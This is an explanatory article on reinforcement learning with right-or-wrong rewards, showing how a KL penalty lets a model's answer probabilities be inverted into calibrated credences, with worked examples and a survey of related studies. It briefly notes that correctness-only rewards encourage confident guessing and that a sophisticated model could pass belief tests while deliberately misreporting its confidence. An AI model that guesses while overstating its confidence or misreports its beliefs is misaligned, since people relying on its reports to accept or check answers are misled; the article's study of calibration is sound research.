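# Recovering credences from language models trained only on right-or-wrong rewards

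## Right-or-wrong training and what it does to answer probabilities

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by having a program mark each answer right or wrong, then making the right answers more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. RLVR raises accuracy, but it also changes the probabilities with which a model gives its answers, which makes them hard to interpret as degrees of confidence.

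A language model picks each word by a weighted random draw, so its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a tuned model answers the same mathematics question a hundred times and gives the same answer 95 times. Is it 95% sure? *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives a practical reason to ask. Some systems use a model's confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to check, so they accept a confident wrong answer without checking it.

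The 95% figure only describes how often the model gives the answer, but the person wants a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The credence c(a) is the chance that answer a is correct given what the model can tell about the question. For example, suppose the model cannot tell a hundred questions apart in any way that bears on the answer. If the first candidate answer is correct for 70 of them and the second for the other 30, the credences are 0.7 and 0.3, however often the model gives either answer. Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and how often answers are correct, so about 70% of the answers with a probability of 0.7 should be right. A model that gives an answer 95% of the time when its credence is 0.7 is badly calibrated if we treat its answer frequencies as its confidence.

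### Predicting text and earning reward

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point in a very large body of text, and training raises the probability of the word that follows. With enough data, the model's probabilities come to resemble the frequencies in the text. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, call this distribution estimation and distinguish it from response prediction, where the aim is a single correct output. In their example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails, a model that estimates the distribution should produce "heads" at the coin's rate, while a model that has to be right as often as possible should produce "heads" every time.

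Pretrained probabilities are not credences either, because they reflect habits of writing as well as evidence about what is true. Wagner and Abend mention an earlier finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom state a banana's colour when it is yellow.

Reinforcement learning trains the model to earn reward instead of to predict text. The model is now called a policy. For each question, it gives every possible output some probability, and training shifts probability toward the outputs that score well. An output is the whole text, including the reasoning, so many different outputs can end in the same answer. π(a) is the total probability of all the outputs that end in answer a, and q(a) is the probability of the same answer under the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning.

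### One step on a mathematics question

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on this kind of training, gives a simple example. A model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box. A short program then extracts the boxed number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the checker can run the model's code against a set of tests.

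A training step repeats this for several attempts at several questions. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of its R1 model, each step used 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If four of the 16 attempts at the prime-number question reach 77, the average reward is 0.25. The update makes the words in those four outputs a little more probable in that context, because their reward is above the average, and makes the words in the other twelve less probable. On the next pass, perhaps five or six attempts in 16 will reach 77. The checker tests only the final number, so a lucky guess earns the same reward of 1 as a careful derivation.

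DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps. R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The idea is old. Lambert remarks that updating a model according to whether its answer is correct is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. In 2022 and 2023, STaR and TRICE used known correct answers to improve the reasoning that language models write out, and VinePPO followed with rewards of 1 or 0 on two standard collections of mathematics problems. The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, a 2024 project that Lambert worked on. The team had first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards, but a checker does not always need a single true answer. A set of tests, for example, can accept many different correct programs. According to Lambert, the first models to use such training successfully were OpenAI's o1, previewed in September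 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. The rest of the industry followed quickly, and his book lists more than twenty technical reports on reasoning models from 2025.

### What the reward favours

Take the question with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 again, and leave out everything except the reward. If the policy gives the first answer with probability π, its average reward is

0.7π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.3 + 0.4π.

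This is a straight line that rises all the way to π = 1, so moving probability from the second answer to the first increases the average reward even when π is already above 0.7. Always giving the first answer earns 0.7 on average. A policy that gave the two answers in proportion to their credences would earn 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, because in 30% of its attempts it would choose the answer that is right only 30% of the time.

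Psychologists call the two strategies maximising and probability matching. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, a study of human and non-human primates, illustrates them with the same numbers, using two buttons that give a reward on 70% and 30% of trials. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, a tutorial on models of perception, distinguishes having a credence from choosing a response. Someone learns that a person has long hair and calculates, from the assumed shares of long-haired women and men, that the person is a woman with probability 0.727. A maximiser answers "woman" every time, while a matcher does so in 72.7% of cases. Both hold the same credence, but an observer who sees only the responses can recover it only from the matcher, because the maximiser would respond identically at 0.55 or 0.99.

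Rewarding only correctness trains a model to maximise its chance of being right. It also encourages guessing, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) both point out. If a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with a one-in-twenty chance of being right has an expected reward 0.05 higher than saying "I don't know".

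Right-or-wrong training pushes a model toward a single answer except when several outputs are certain to be marked correct. Every mixture of those outputs earns the full reward of 1, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in its proposition that, without some term to preserve randomness, any optimal policy puts all its probability on one output. Spreading probability over several outputs still never has a higher expected reward than putting it all on the best one, and its expected reward is lower when the credences differ.

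Ma and colleagues also measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, and testing it on AIME problems from 2024. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and by the end it hardly varied from problem to problem. To measure overconfidence, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups where confidence exceeded accuracy. That gap grew from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence existed before this round of training, and the reward made it moderately worse. The result covers only one model and one competition, but its direction matches what the arithmetic predicts.

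One remedy is to change the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model states a confidence along with its answer and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the true chance of being right is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and about 0.27 for stating 0.95, so honest reporting earns a higher reward. This method requires a new training run. Recovering credences from an ordinary right-or-wrong run requires something else in the training that holds the policy back from certainty by an amount that depends on the credence.

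### The penalty for drifting

Many RLVR runs contain such a thing. Developers often subtract from the reward a cost for moving away from the reference model, originally to stop the model from losing abilities it already had. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(π, q) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/q(a)),

where the sum runs over all the answers. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly and grows as they part. The KL penalty is this divergence times a weight, beta (β), which the developer sets. The full objective is then the expected reward minus beta times the divergence:

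J(π) = Σ π(a)c(a) − β KL(π, q).

Real training applies the penalty to whole outputs, not just final answers, but a simplified version that applies it only to answers is enough to show how the two terms oppose each other. We can compare three policies, assuming the reference model gave the two answers equally often.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL from the even split | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.5 |
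|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the even split | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Match the credences (70/30) | 0.58 | 0.082 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Always give the first answer | 0.70 | 0.693 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

With β = 0.1, always giving the first answer scores clearly higher than matching the credences, and the best policy gives the first answer about 98% of the time. With β = 0.5, the penalty for always giving the first answer outweighs the extra reward, and the best policy gives it about 69% of the time. This is close to the credence of 0.7 only by coincidence, since at β = 0.2 the best policy gives the first answer 88% of the time. The penalty does not reward honesty any more than the bare reward does. It keeps the policy short of certainty by an amount that depends on the credences, the reference model and β.

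In practice, beta can be very small. DeepSeek set it to 0.001 for R1-Zero. Taken at face value, that would make the penalty for moving from an even split to complete certainty 0.0007 of reward, against a gain of 0.2 in the example above. Some developers omit the penalty. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as optional, and Dymetman notes recent work that argues for dropping it as needlessly conservative when models reason at length.

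### Working backwards

If training has reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty, each answer's final probability is its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of c(a)/β, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. Anyone who knows how far training moved the probabilities, and the penalty's strength β, can in principle reverse this calculation to recover the credences. For the model that gives one answer 95% of the time, assume two possible answers, an even start and credences that add up to 1. The 95% then corresponds to a credence of about 0.65 if β was 0.1, and about 0.79 if β was 0.2. This is consistent with the statement in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that a reward for correctness does not produce calibration, because the output probabilities stay miscalibrated and reversing the calculation corrects them afterwards.

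The correction depends on a number of conditions, and real training runs can break any of them:

- There has to be one definite credence to recover. A model that reasons in writing can tell more about a question at the end of its reasoning than at the start, and Lambert notes that training may revisit the same few questions hundreds of times, which gives a model the chance to learn their answers outright.
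- Beta has to be above zero, and the person doing the calculation has to know it.
- The reward has to track correctness and nothing else. DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero gave equal weight to the format of the output, automatic graders make mistakes, and human approval is a different thing from being right.
- The algorithm has to optimise the objective above, with one fixed reference model. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.
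- Someone has to measure π(a) and q(a) accurately, including for answers that a model gives once in many thousands of attempts.
- Training has to end at the optimum. It can stop too early, or it can collapse onto a handful of outputs.
- The recovered credences have to agree with how often the answers are in fact correct, and to do so better than estimates that are easier to get.

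## Choosing which credence to recover

Each training question has a fixed correct answer, so a given response always earns the same reward. Since the reward for a single question involves no uncertainty, it is hard to say what credence there is to recover.

Suppose a model has been trained on a question often enough to recognise it, and training has reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty. With β = 0.1, the right answer is now about 22,000 times (e^(1/0.1)) more probable relative to a wrong one than it was under the reference model. The policy gives the right answer 99.6% of the time if the reference model gave it 1% of the time, and 99.995% of the time if the reference model gave it 50% of the time. In both cases, working backwards returns a credence of 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. The calculation is correct, but it only shows which answer is right,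 which the developer knew before training started.

### Questions the model cannot tell apart

A degree of belief can arise when the model cannot tell several questions apart. Imagine ten questions, each asking whether a certain village had more than a thousand inhabitants in 1900. The model knows nothing about the villages except that all ten are in a coal-mining district. The right answer is "yes" for seven of them and "no" for three. The model therefore says "yes" with the same probability π each time, and its average reward is

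(7π + 3(1 − π))/10 = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π).

This is the same expression as for a single question with credences of 0.7 and 0.3. Each reward is either 1 or 0, but training can adjust only the shared π, so the effect is the same as if every "yes" had a 70% chance of being right. If the starting policy is split 50/50 and β = 0.2, the best policy again gives the likelier answer 88% of the time, and working backwards from 88% recovers a credence of 0.7.

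If the model later memorises all ten villages, the recovered credences become 1 for the "yes" villages and 0 for the others. At first, it may memorise only some of them. Once it has memorised two of the "yes" villages, "yes" is right for five of the remaining eight, so the recovered credence for those eight falls from 0.7 to 0.625, although the model has learned nothing new about mining districts.

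The example assumes a shared policy, which gives the same probabilities on all ten questions. Real models use one set of weights for all questions, so an update on one village also affects the others. But the villages have different names, and with enough repetition a model can use the names to learn different probabilities for each village.

It also assumes that the reference model started with the same probabilities on all ten. Suppose instead that it said "yes" 50% of the time for half the villages and 99% of the time for the other half, while the tuned policy still treated them all alike. The penalty would then pull the policy toward the geometric mean of the starting probabilities, which is about 91% after rescaling, rather than their ordinary average of 74.5%. With β = 0.2, using the ordinary average would give a credence of 0.82 instead of 0.7.

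Finally, the ten questions have to count equally. If the three "no" questions came up twice as often as the others, "yes" would be right in 7 of every 13 attempts, and the credence would be 0.54.

### Four numbers one might want

The 0.7 in this example is the group rate, which is the fraction of correct answers among questions that the model treats alike. The reward depends directly on the group rate, so it is the natural target for the inversion. It is useful for deciding which answers to accept, since about 30% of the answers with a group rate of 0.7 will be wrong. The group rate depends on the questions and on how the model groups them, and it exists whether or not the model has an estimate of it.

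Someone might instead want the model's credence before reasoning, which is how sure it is after only reading the question. This credence helps to decide whether a question is worth a long computation or should go to a person. If the policy answers immediately and training has reached the optimum, the policy behaves as if this credence equalled the group rate. With too little training, it may behave, for example, as if its credence were 0.6 when the group rate is 0.7. For a model that reasons first, π(a) is an average over many possible chains of reasoning.

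The credence after a given chain of reasoning is more useful to someone judging one particular answer. The model may start at 0.7, recall that the village had a railway junction, and end at 0.9. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Differences between the pieces explained about half the variance in the probabilities a model stated for the same case. A single "credence in the answer" therefore leaves out a good deal if the model has already reasoned.

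The inversion is badly suited to this number. If the reasoning ends with "so the population was about 1,400", the tuned policy and the reference model will both almost certainly output "yes" next. Training has mostly changed how likely the model is to produce that reasoning, and has barely changed the probability of "yes" once the reasoning is there.

The last candidate is q(a), the probability the reference model assigns to the answer. It is easy to obtain and provides a baseline that any recovered credence should beat. The inversion removes its effect from the final probability. If the reference model had said "yes" to the village questions only 20% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.2 would say it 65% of the time instead of 88%, but the recovered credence would still be 0.7.

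Using the group rate for questions outside the training set requires two further assumptions. The first is that the model's probabilities moved as far on the new questions as on the training questions it treats as similar. The model never received a reward on the new questions, so its probabilities there moved only as a side effect of training on others, and the assumption may fail if the model has memorised the similar training questions. The second is that the group rate is the same among the new questions. If only 40% of the mining villages in a new set had more than a thousand inhabitants, the model's probabilities would not reflect this, and the inversion would still return 0.7.

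### Is the result a credence?

So far, a credence of 0.7 has meant little more than a success rate of 70%. Keeling and Street distinguish two stricter meanings in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024). On the mentalist view, a credence is a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. On the behaviourist view, which is common in economics, it is a number an observer works out from an agent's choices. If the choices are consistent enough, they match those of someone who maximises expected benefit given certain degrees of belief, and the observer calls those degrees the agent's credences.

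Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it in the mentalist sense. These researchers cite a model's reports and how often it gives each answer as evidence, rather than a consistent pattern of choices, and many of them want models to be honest about their internal states. Keeling and Street think such states plausibly exist but find the evidence inconclusive. Some of it comes from probes, small networks that use a model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But a model's internal activity could carry information about truth without that information being a belief, let alone a belief held to some degree. A probe could also succeed if the model had desires that happened to line up with the truth.

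Keeling and Street also doubt that answer frequencies would reveal a credence if there were one. The frequencies depend on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable words. The policy that says "yes" 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 says it 98% of the time at 0.5, and someone who inverted that second figure would recover a credence of 0.9 instead of 0.7. They suggest that a temperature of 1, with no restriction on which words the model can pick, would avoid this distortion. They still object that nobody has shown why credences should appear in the frequencies at all.

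Right-or-wrong training with a KL penalty offers a possible reason, because it raises each answer's frequency by an amount that depends on its chance of being correct. This is a good reply if credence is meant in the behaviourist sense. It does not settle the mentalist question, because a network could tend to say "yes" 88% of the time without representing 0.7 internally.

#### Reading belief from "yes" and "no"

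Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are more willing to credit some tuned models with beliefs. They start from the idea that a false belief is defective, whereas imagining something false is not. The internal states of a pretrained model serve to predict text, so a state that misrepresents the world is not defective if it predicts text well. They therefore hold that pretrained models generally have no beliefs, but that tuning for truthfulness can give those states a new function and so turn them into beliefs.

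They mainly have human feedback in mind, and they acknowledge that it may only connect a model to what the raters believe. A checker with a correct answer key avoids this problem, so by their standard we should have more reason to attribute beliefs to a model trained with RLVR than to one trained on human ratings, at least on the subjects the checker covers.

To measure how strongly a model believes a statement p, they consider the question "Is it the case that p?" They add up the model's probabilities for all the answers that agree, then divide by the total for answers that agree or disagree. If the model agrees 60% of the time, disagrees 20% and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The method applies to any statement and uses only probabilities that the model already produces. It covers only what they call revealed belief, so it would fail for a model that lies.

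Keeling and Street reject the same formula because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the statement, and because a model's probabilities can change when someone rewords the question. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies on purpose. They treat "I am quite sure" as a comment on the model's state, which one can compare with its credence. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about hedging, but it doesn't address the one about rewording.

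Right-or-wrong training causes a more serious problem for the formula. If the model starts out equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", β is 0.1 and the credence is 0.7, the best policy answers "yes" 98% of the time, so the formula returns 0.98 instead of 0.7. The training that is supposed to turn the model's states into beliefs also makes the probability of "yes" a poor guide to how strong those beliefs are.

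Hofweber and colleagues also draw on an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation. The sum of the squared errors is 0.40 if the statement is true and 0.80 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would lower these sums to 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate either way. A real model's credences can break these rules, but group rates can't as long as each question has exactly one right answer and the calculation includes every possible answer.

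#### Stating a probability instead

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, apply their distinction between distribution estimation and response prediction to all such readings. They call it a "category error" to treat the probability of an answer as confidence in it. In one of their examples, two models give the same date of birth for a person, but one adds that it is not sure. To be accurate, both should give their best guess every time, so the frequency of the date cannot show which model is less sure.

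According to Wagner and Abend, the frequencies match the true chances only if the model's estimate is correct and the model answers in proportion to it, as a probability matcher would. They recommend second-order prediction instead, in which the model writes out a probability as its answer. A model that aims to be accurate then has a reason to give the probability it believes, because that is the answer it has to get right.

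This is a strong argument against reading π(a) as a credence, but the inversion does not read it that way, because it first undoes the effect of the reward and the penalty. Wagner and Abend mention that developers penalise distance from the pretraining distribution, but do not analyse how the penalty changes the probabilities. The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method", which is too strong if the conditions for the inversion hold.

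Stated probabilities are still much easier to get, since they require neither β nor a reference model. But Wagner and Abend concede that these probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and right-or-wrong training doesn't reward a model for stating them accurately.

### Checking a credence against decisions

The behaviourist view suggests a test for any proposed credence, whether a model states it or someone recovers it. Wilder, a co-author of *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, argues in a blog post that attributing beliefs to a system is useful if it helps an observer predict what the system will do. Those predictions have to come from treating the system as at least roughly rational, not just from its being predictable, as a clock is. Without the assumption of rationality, any behaviour would fit some sufficiently strange set of beliefs and preferences.

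Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this idea into a test. They consider agents that maximise expected benefit minus a penalty that depends on how they spread probability over their actions. In one example, the penalty is the KL divergence from a default policy. The best policy under the RLVR objective with a KL penalty behaves in the same way.

If such an agent reports its belief truthfully, the report should contain everything it knows about the outcome that affects its decision, so someone who has the report should learn nothing more about the outcome from seeing the decision. The agent's decisions should also shift in a consistent direction as its belief rises. Testing for these properties does not require knowing what the agent wants.

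Yamin and colleagues applied it to four medical tasks on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They used GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model gave a probability that a patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decision contained information about the patient that its stated probability left out, even after recalibration. The missing information was usually modest. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Decisions mostly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose, but Llama on the fever task was a clear exception.

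Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief could account for many different responses. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in kidney-disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one degree of belief for each case from some responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the number inferred from all the other responses. Weaker models did much worse.

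Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic can accept these results and still deny that the models believe anything. Yamin and colleagues describe passing their own test as "closer to failing to falsify" the reported belief than to proving it. A sufficiently sophisticated model could also pass while deliberately misreporting. But a number that explains a model's decisions is useful to someone who wants to know which answers to trust, even if we don't know whether the model believes anything.

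A recovered credence could be tested the same way, but the decisions would have to come from a different task. The inversion calculates the credence from the model's answer probabilities, so with equal starting probabilities those answers would shift in the right direction automatically. A bet would be more informative. Say the model answers "yes" 98% of the time, the recovered credence is 0.7, and the model is offered a bet that wins 1 point if "yes" is right and loses 9 points if it is wrong. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of "yes" is above 0.9, so the model should refuse if it acts on 0.7 and accept if it acts on 0.98. A refusal from a weaker model would be harder to interpret, because Smolin and Wilder found that such models often needed a higher probability before acting when the same decision took the form of a bet.

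## The formula and its inversion when beta is known

Recovering a credence takes two calculations. The first finds the policy that best balances reward and penalty, and the second inverts the first to get the credence from the policy.

In this invented example, a question has three possible answers, exactly one of which is right. The reference model gives these answers with probabilities q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the credences are c = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and β = 0.2. The example's figures come from the formulas rather than from a training run.

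### Finding the best policy

The best policy is the one that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a)c(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/q(a)).

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, go through the algebra line by line. The main step is to write the reward as a logarithm too. Since c(a) = β ln(e^(c(a)/β)), the objective is equal to

J(π) = −β Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / (q(a)·e^(c(a)/β))).

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities q(a)·e^(c(a)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their total Z:

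Z = Σ q(a)·e^(c(a)/β).

Dividing each quantity by Z gives a proper set of probabilities, π*(a) = q(a)·e^(c(a)/β)/Z, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*).

The policy affects only the last term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative for every other policy. At the optimum, therefore,

π(a) = q(a)·e^(c(a)/β)/Z.

For the three answers, this gives:

| Answer | q | c | e^(c/β) | q·e^(c/β) | π |
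|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 20.09 | 10.04 | 0.857 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.48 | 1.34 | 0.115 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0.028 |

The fifth column adds up to Z = 11.72, so the highest possible J is 0.2 × ln 11.72 = 0.492. Always giving the first answer scores 0.461, matching the credences scores 0.452, and staying with the reference model scores 0.41.

Cai and colleagues use a fixed reward for each answer, whereas a credence is an average over questions the model cannot tell apart. The algebra is the same, because J contains only the average reward for each answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the objective with the expected reward and shows that the best policy is unique and gives nonzero probability to every answer the reference model can give. Each log-ratio, ln(π(a)/q(a)), is therefore finite.

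Real training penalises whole outputs, so the formula applies directly to outputs. It also applies to answers if all the outputs that end in the same answer have the same expected reward. Training then multiplies the probability of each of those outputs, and therefore their total probability, by the same factor. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the general rule that, at the optimum, outputs with the same reward keep the proportions they had under the reference model.

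The exponential formula is specific to this objective. If the two distributions in the divergence are swapped, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum βq(a)/(λ − c(a)), where λ is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, has yet another optimum. The exponential formula also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network may be unable to represent the best one.

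### Reward as evidence

The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and that Ziebart derived it for reinforcement learning in 2010, in the special case where the reference gives every option the same probability.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results into a posterior. In this account, the reference model is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the fit to the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty is then an attempt to approximate a fixed target distribution, which explains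 why the penalty helps preserve the variety of a model's outputs.

The posterior π(a) is the probability of producing answer a, not the probability a rational person would give to a being correct. Korbak and colleagues illustrate their derivation with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the policy becomes the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive, as Bayes' rule requires.

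The expected right-or-wrong reward for an answer is the credence in that answer, with no logarithm to cancel the exponential in the formula. In the example, the first answer is twice as likely to be correct as the second. With the logarithmic reward and β = 1, training would double the odds of the first answer against the second. With the right-or-wrong reward, training multiplies those odds by e^(0.3/0.2), or about 4.5, at β = 0.2, and would multiply them by about 1,800 at β = 0.04. Training therefore exaggerates differences between credences by an amount that depends on β, and the inversion has to undo this.

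### Running the formula backwards

Taking the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives

c(a) = β ln(π(a)/q(a)) + β ln Z.

*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states this equation for a checker that marks each output 1 or 0, and credits it to earlier work on preference training and control. The first term on the right is called the implicit reward. It is easy to calculate for whole outputs, because the log-ratio of an output is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the same equation and warns that a model need not satisfy it unless the model is at the optimum.

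The log-ratios in the example are 0.539, −0.961 and −1.961 nats. Multiplying them by 0.2 gives 0.108, −0.192 and −0.392, and adding β ln Z = 0.492 to each returns the credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

An outsider wouldn't know the Z used in this last step, because calculating it from its definition requires the credences they want to find. Without Z, the log-ratios still give the differences between credences. The first two log-ratios differ by 1.5 nats, so the first answer's credence is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 higher than the second's. But the two credences could be 0.6 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.2.

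The missing constant, β ln Z, is the credence at which an answer would keep its starting probability. Answers with higher credences gain probability, and those with lower credences lose it. The second answer's credence and starting probability were both 0.3, but its probability fell to 0.115 because its credence was below the constant, 0.492.

The constant is the same for every answer to a question, so ranking the answers doesn't require it. But Yang and colleagues advise against ranking a model's solutions by implicit reward, because its size grows with the length of the solution and wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones. At the exact optimum, all correct solutions to a question would have the same log-ratio regardless of length, so this dependence on length suggests that real policies depart from the formula.

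### Fixing the constant

One more fact is enough to find the constant. If exactly one of K listed answers is correct, their credences add up to 1. Write ℓ(a) for the log-ratio of answer a and ℓ̄ for the mean log-ratio of all K answers. Adding up the inverted formula over the whole list gives

1 = Kβℓ̄ + Kβ ln Z,

so β ln Z = 1/K − βℓ̄. Substituting this back gives

c(a) = 1/K + β(ℓ(a) − ℓ̄).

This is simple algebra that Yang and colleagues do not use. The formula starts every answer at a credence of 1/K, then raises it for answers that moved up more than the mean and lowers it for the rest. The mean is unweighted, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

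Someone who knows only q, β and the rounded policy (0.857, 0.115, 0.028) can recover the credences. The log-ratios are 0.539, −0.959 and −1.966, with a mean of −0.795. The first answer's log-ratio is 1.334 above the mean, so its credence is 0.333 + 0.2 × 1.334 = 0.600. The same calculation gives 0.301 and 0.099 for the other two, with small errors due to rounding.

With only two answers, the formula simplifies to

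c = 1/2 + (β/2)(logit π − logit q),

where the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). For the earlier example of a model that gives one answer 95% of the time after an even start, logit π is 2.94 and logit q is 0, which is where the credences of 0.65 and 0.79 came from.

#### When the list is incomplete

Open questions rarely come with a complete list of answers. If the listed answers have a total credence of s, the same algebra gives

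c(a) = s/K + β(ℓ(a) − ℓ̄).

Suppose someone lists only the first two answers in the example, which have a total credence of 0.9 and a mean log-ratio of −0.211. The first answer's credence is then 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.6, and the second's is 0.3. If the person wrongly assumes the list is complete, they get 0.65 and 0.35 instead. The difference between the two credences is still right, but each is 0.05 too high, which is half of the missing 0.1.

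The list also can't contain duplicates. "0.5" and "1/2" are the same answer to a mathematics question, and counting them separately would make the credences add up to more than 1. For a programming task, where many programs can pass the tests, s becomes the expected number of correct programs on the list.

When s is unknown, other facts can determine the constant. An answer that is certainly wrong has a credence of 0, so its log-ratio must be −ln Z. In the example, training would cut the probability of any such answer to about 8.5% of its starting value, and measuring that drop would give the constant. A developer with an answer key can also use the tuned model's accuracy, since the constant equals the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. Here that is 0.552 − 0.2 × 0.296 = 0.492. Both methods still assume that training reached the optimum.

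Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by designing a task where the constant is close to zero. They use the probability that a model, after finishing a solution, would produce one particular unused token next. The reference model gives such tokens a probability below e^(−20), or about two in a billion. In theory, rewarding the model for producing the token after correct solutions leaves almost all the probability on tokens that earn nothing, so Z stays close to 1. The token's log-ratio times β then equals the reward.

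This approximation is inaccurate if β is too small. At β = 0.1, a token with a starting probability of e^(−20) adds only e^(−10), or 0.00005, to Z. At β = 0.04 it adds e^5, or about 148, and the constant is 0.2 instead of 0. The method also adds a term to the training objective that trains the model to match the token's score to the checker's verdict, so it cannot recover credences from a finished run that was trained without that term.

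### What the starting probabilities hide

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, although each has a credence of 0.5. Both answers have the same exponential factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so the best policy stays at 0.9 and 0.1 for every β. Someone who saw only the tuned model might think it was 90% sure of the first answer. But the log-ratios between the tuned and reference probabilities are both zero, so the inversion returns 0.5 for each answer.

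A policy can even give more probability to the answer that is less likely to be correct. With the same starting probabilities, credences of 0.4 and 0.6, and β = 0.2, training lowers the odds of the first answer from 9 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. The tuned model still gives that answer 77% of the time, although it is probably wrong. The second answer would be more frequent only if β were below about 0.09. The log-ratios are still in the correct order, because training lowered the first answer's probability and raised the second's.

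Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, use this property to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own correct solutions. At its optimum, reinforcement learning preserves the starting ratio between two equally correct outputs, while self-distillation can widen it. The paper also reports a small simulation with 100 possible actions, in which two separate regions earned the same reward. GRPO with any KL penalty above zero kept both regions, while self-distillation settled on the one the starting policy slightly favoured. This only loosely supports the prediction that reinforcement learning preserves the ratio, since a policy could keep both regions and still change their ratio.

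### How much depends on beta

The same credences can produce very different policies at different values of β. At β = 0.04, the best policy in the three-answer example gives the first answer 99.97% of the time, the second about 0.03% and the third about 1.5 times in a million. The log-ratios are now 0.693, −6.807 and −11.807, with a mean of −5.974. The first answer's log-ratio is 6.667 above the mean, so its credence is 0.333 + 0.04 × 6.667 = 0.6, as before. The other two credences are again 0.3 and 0.1.

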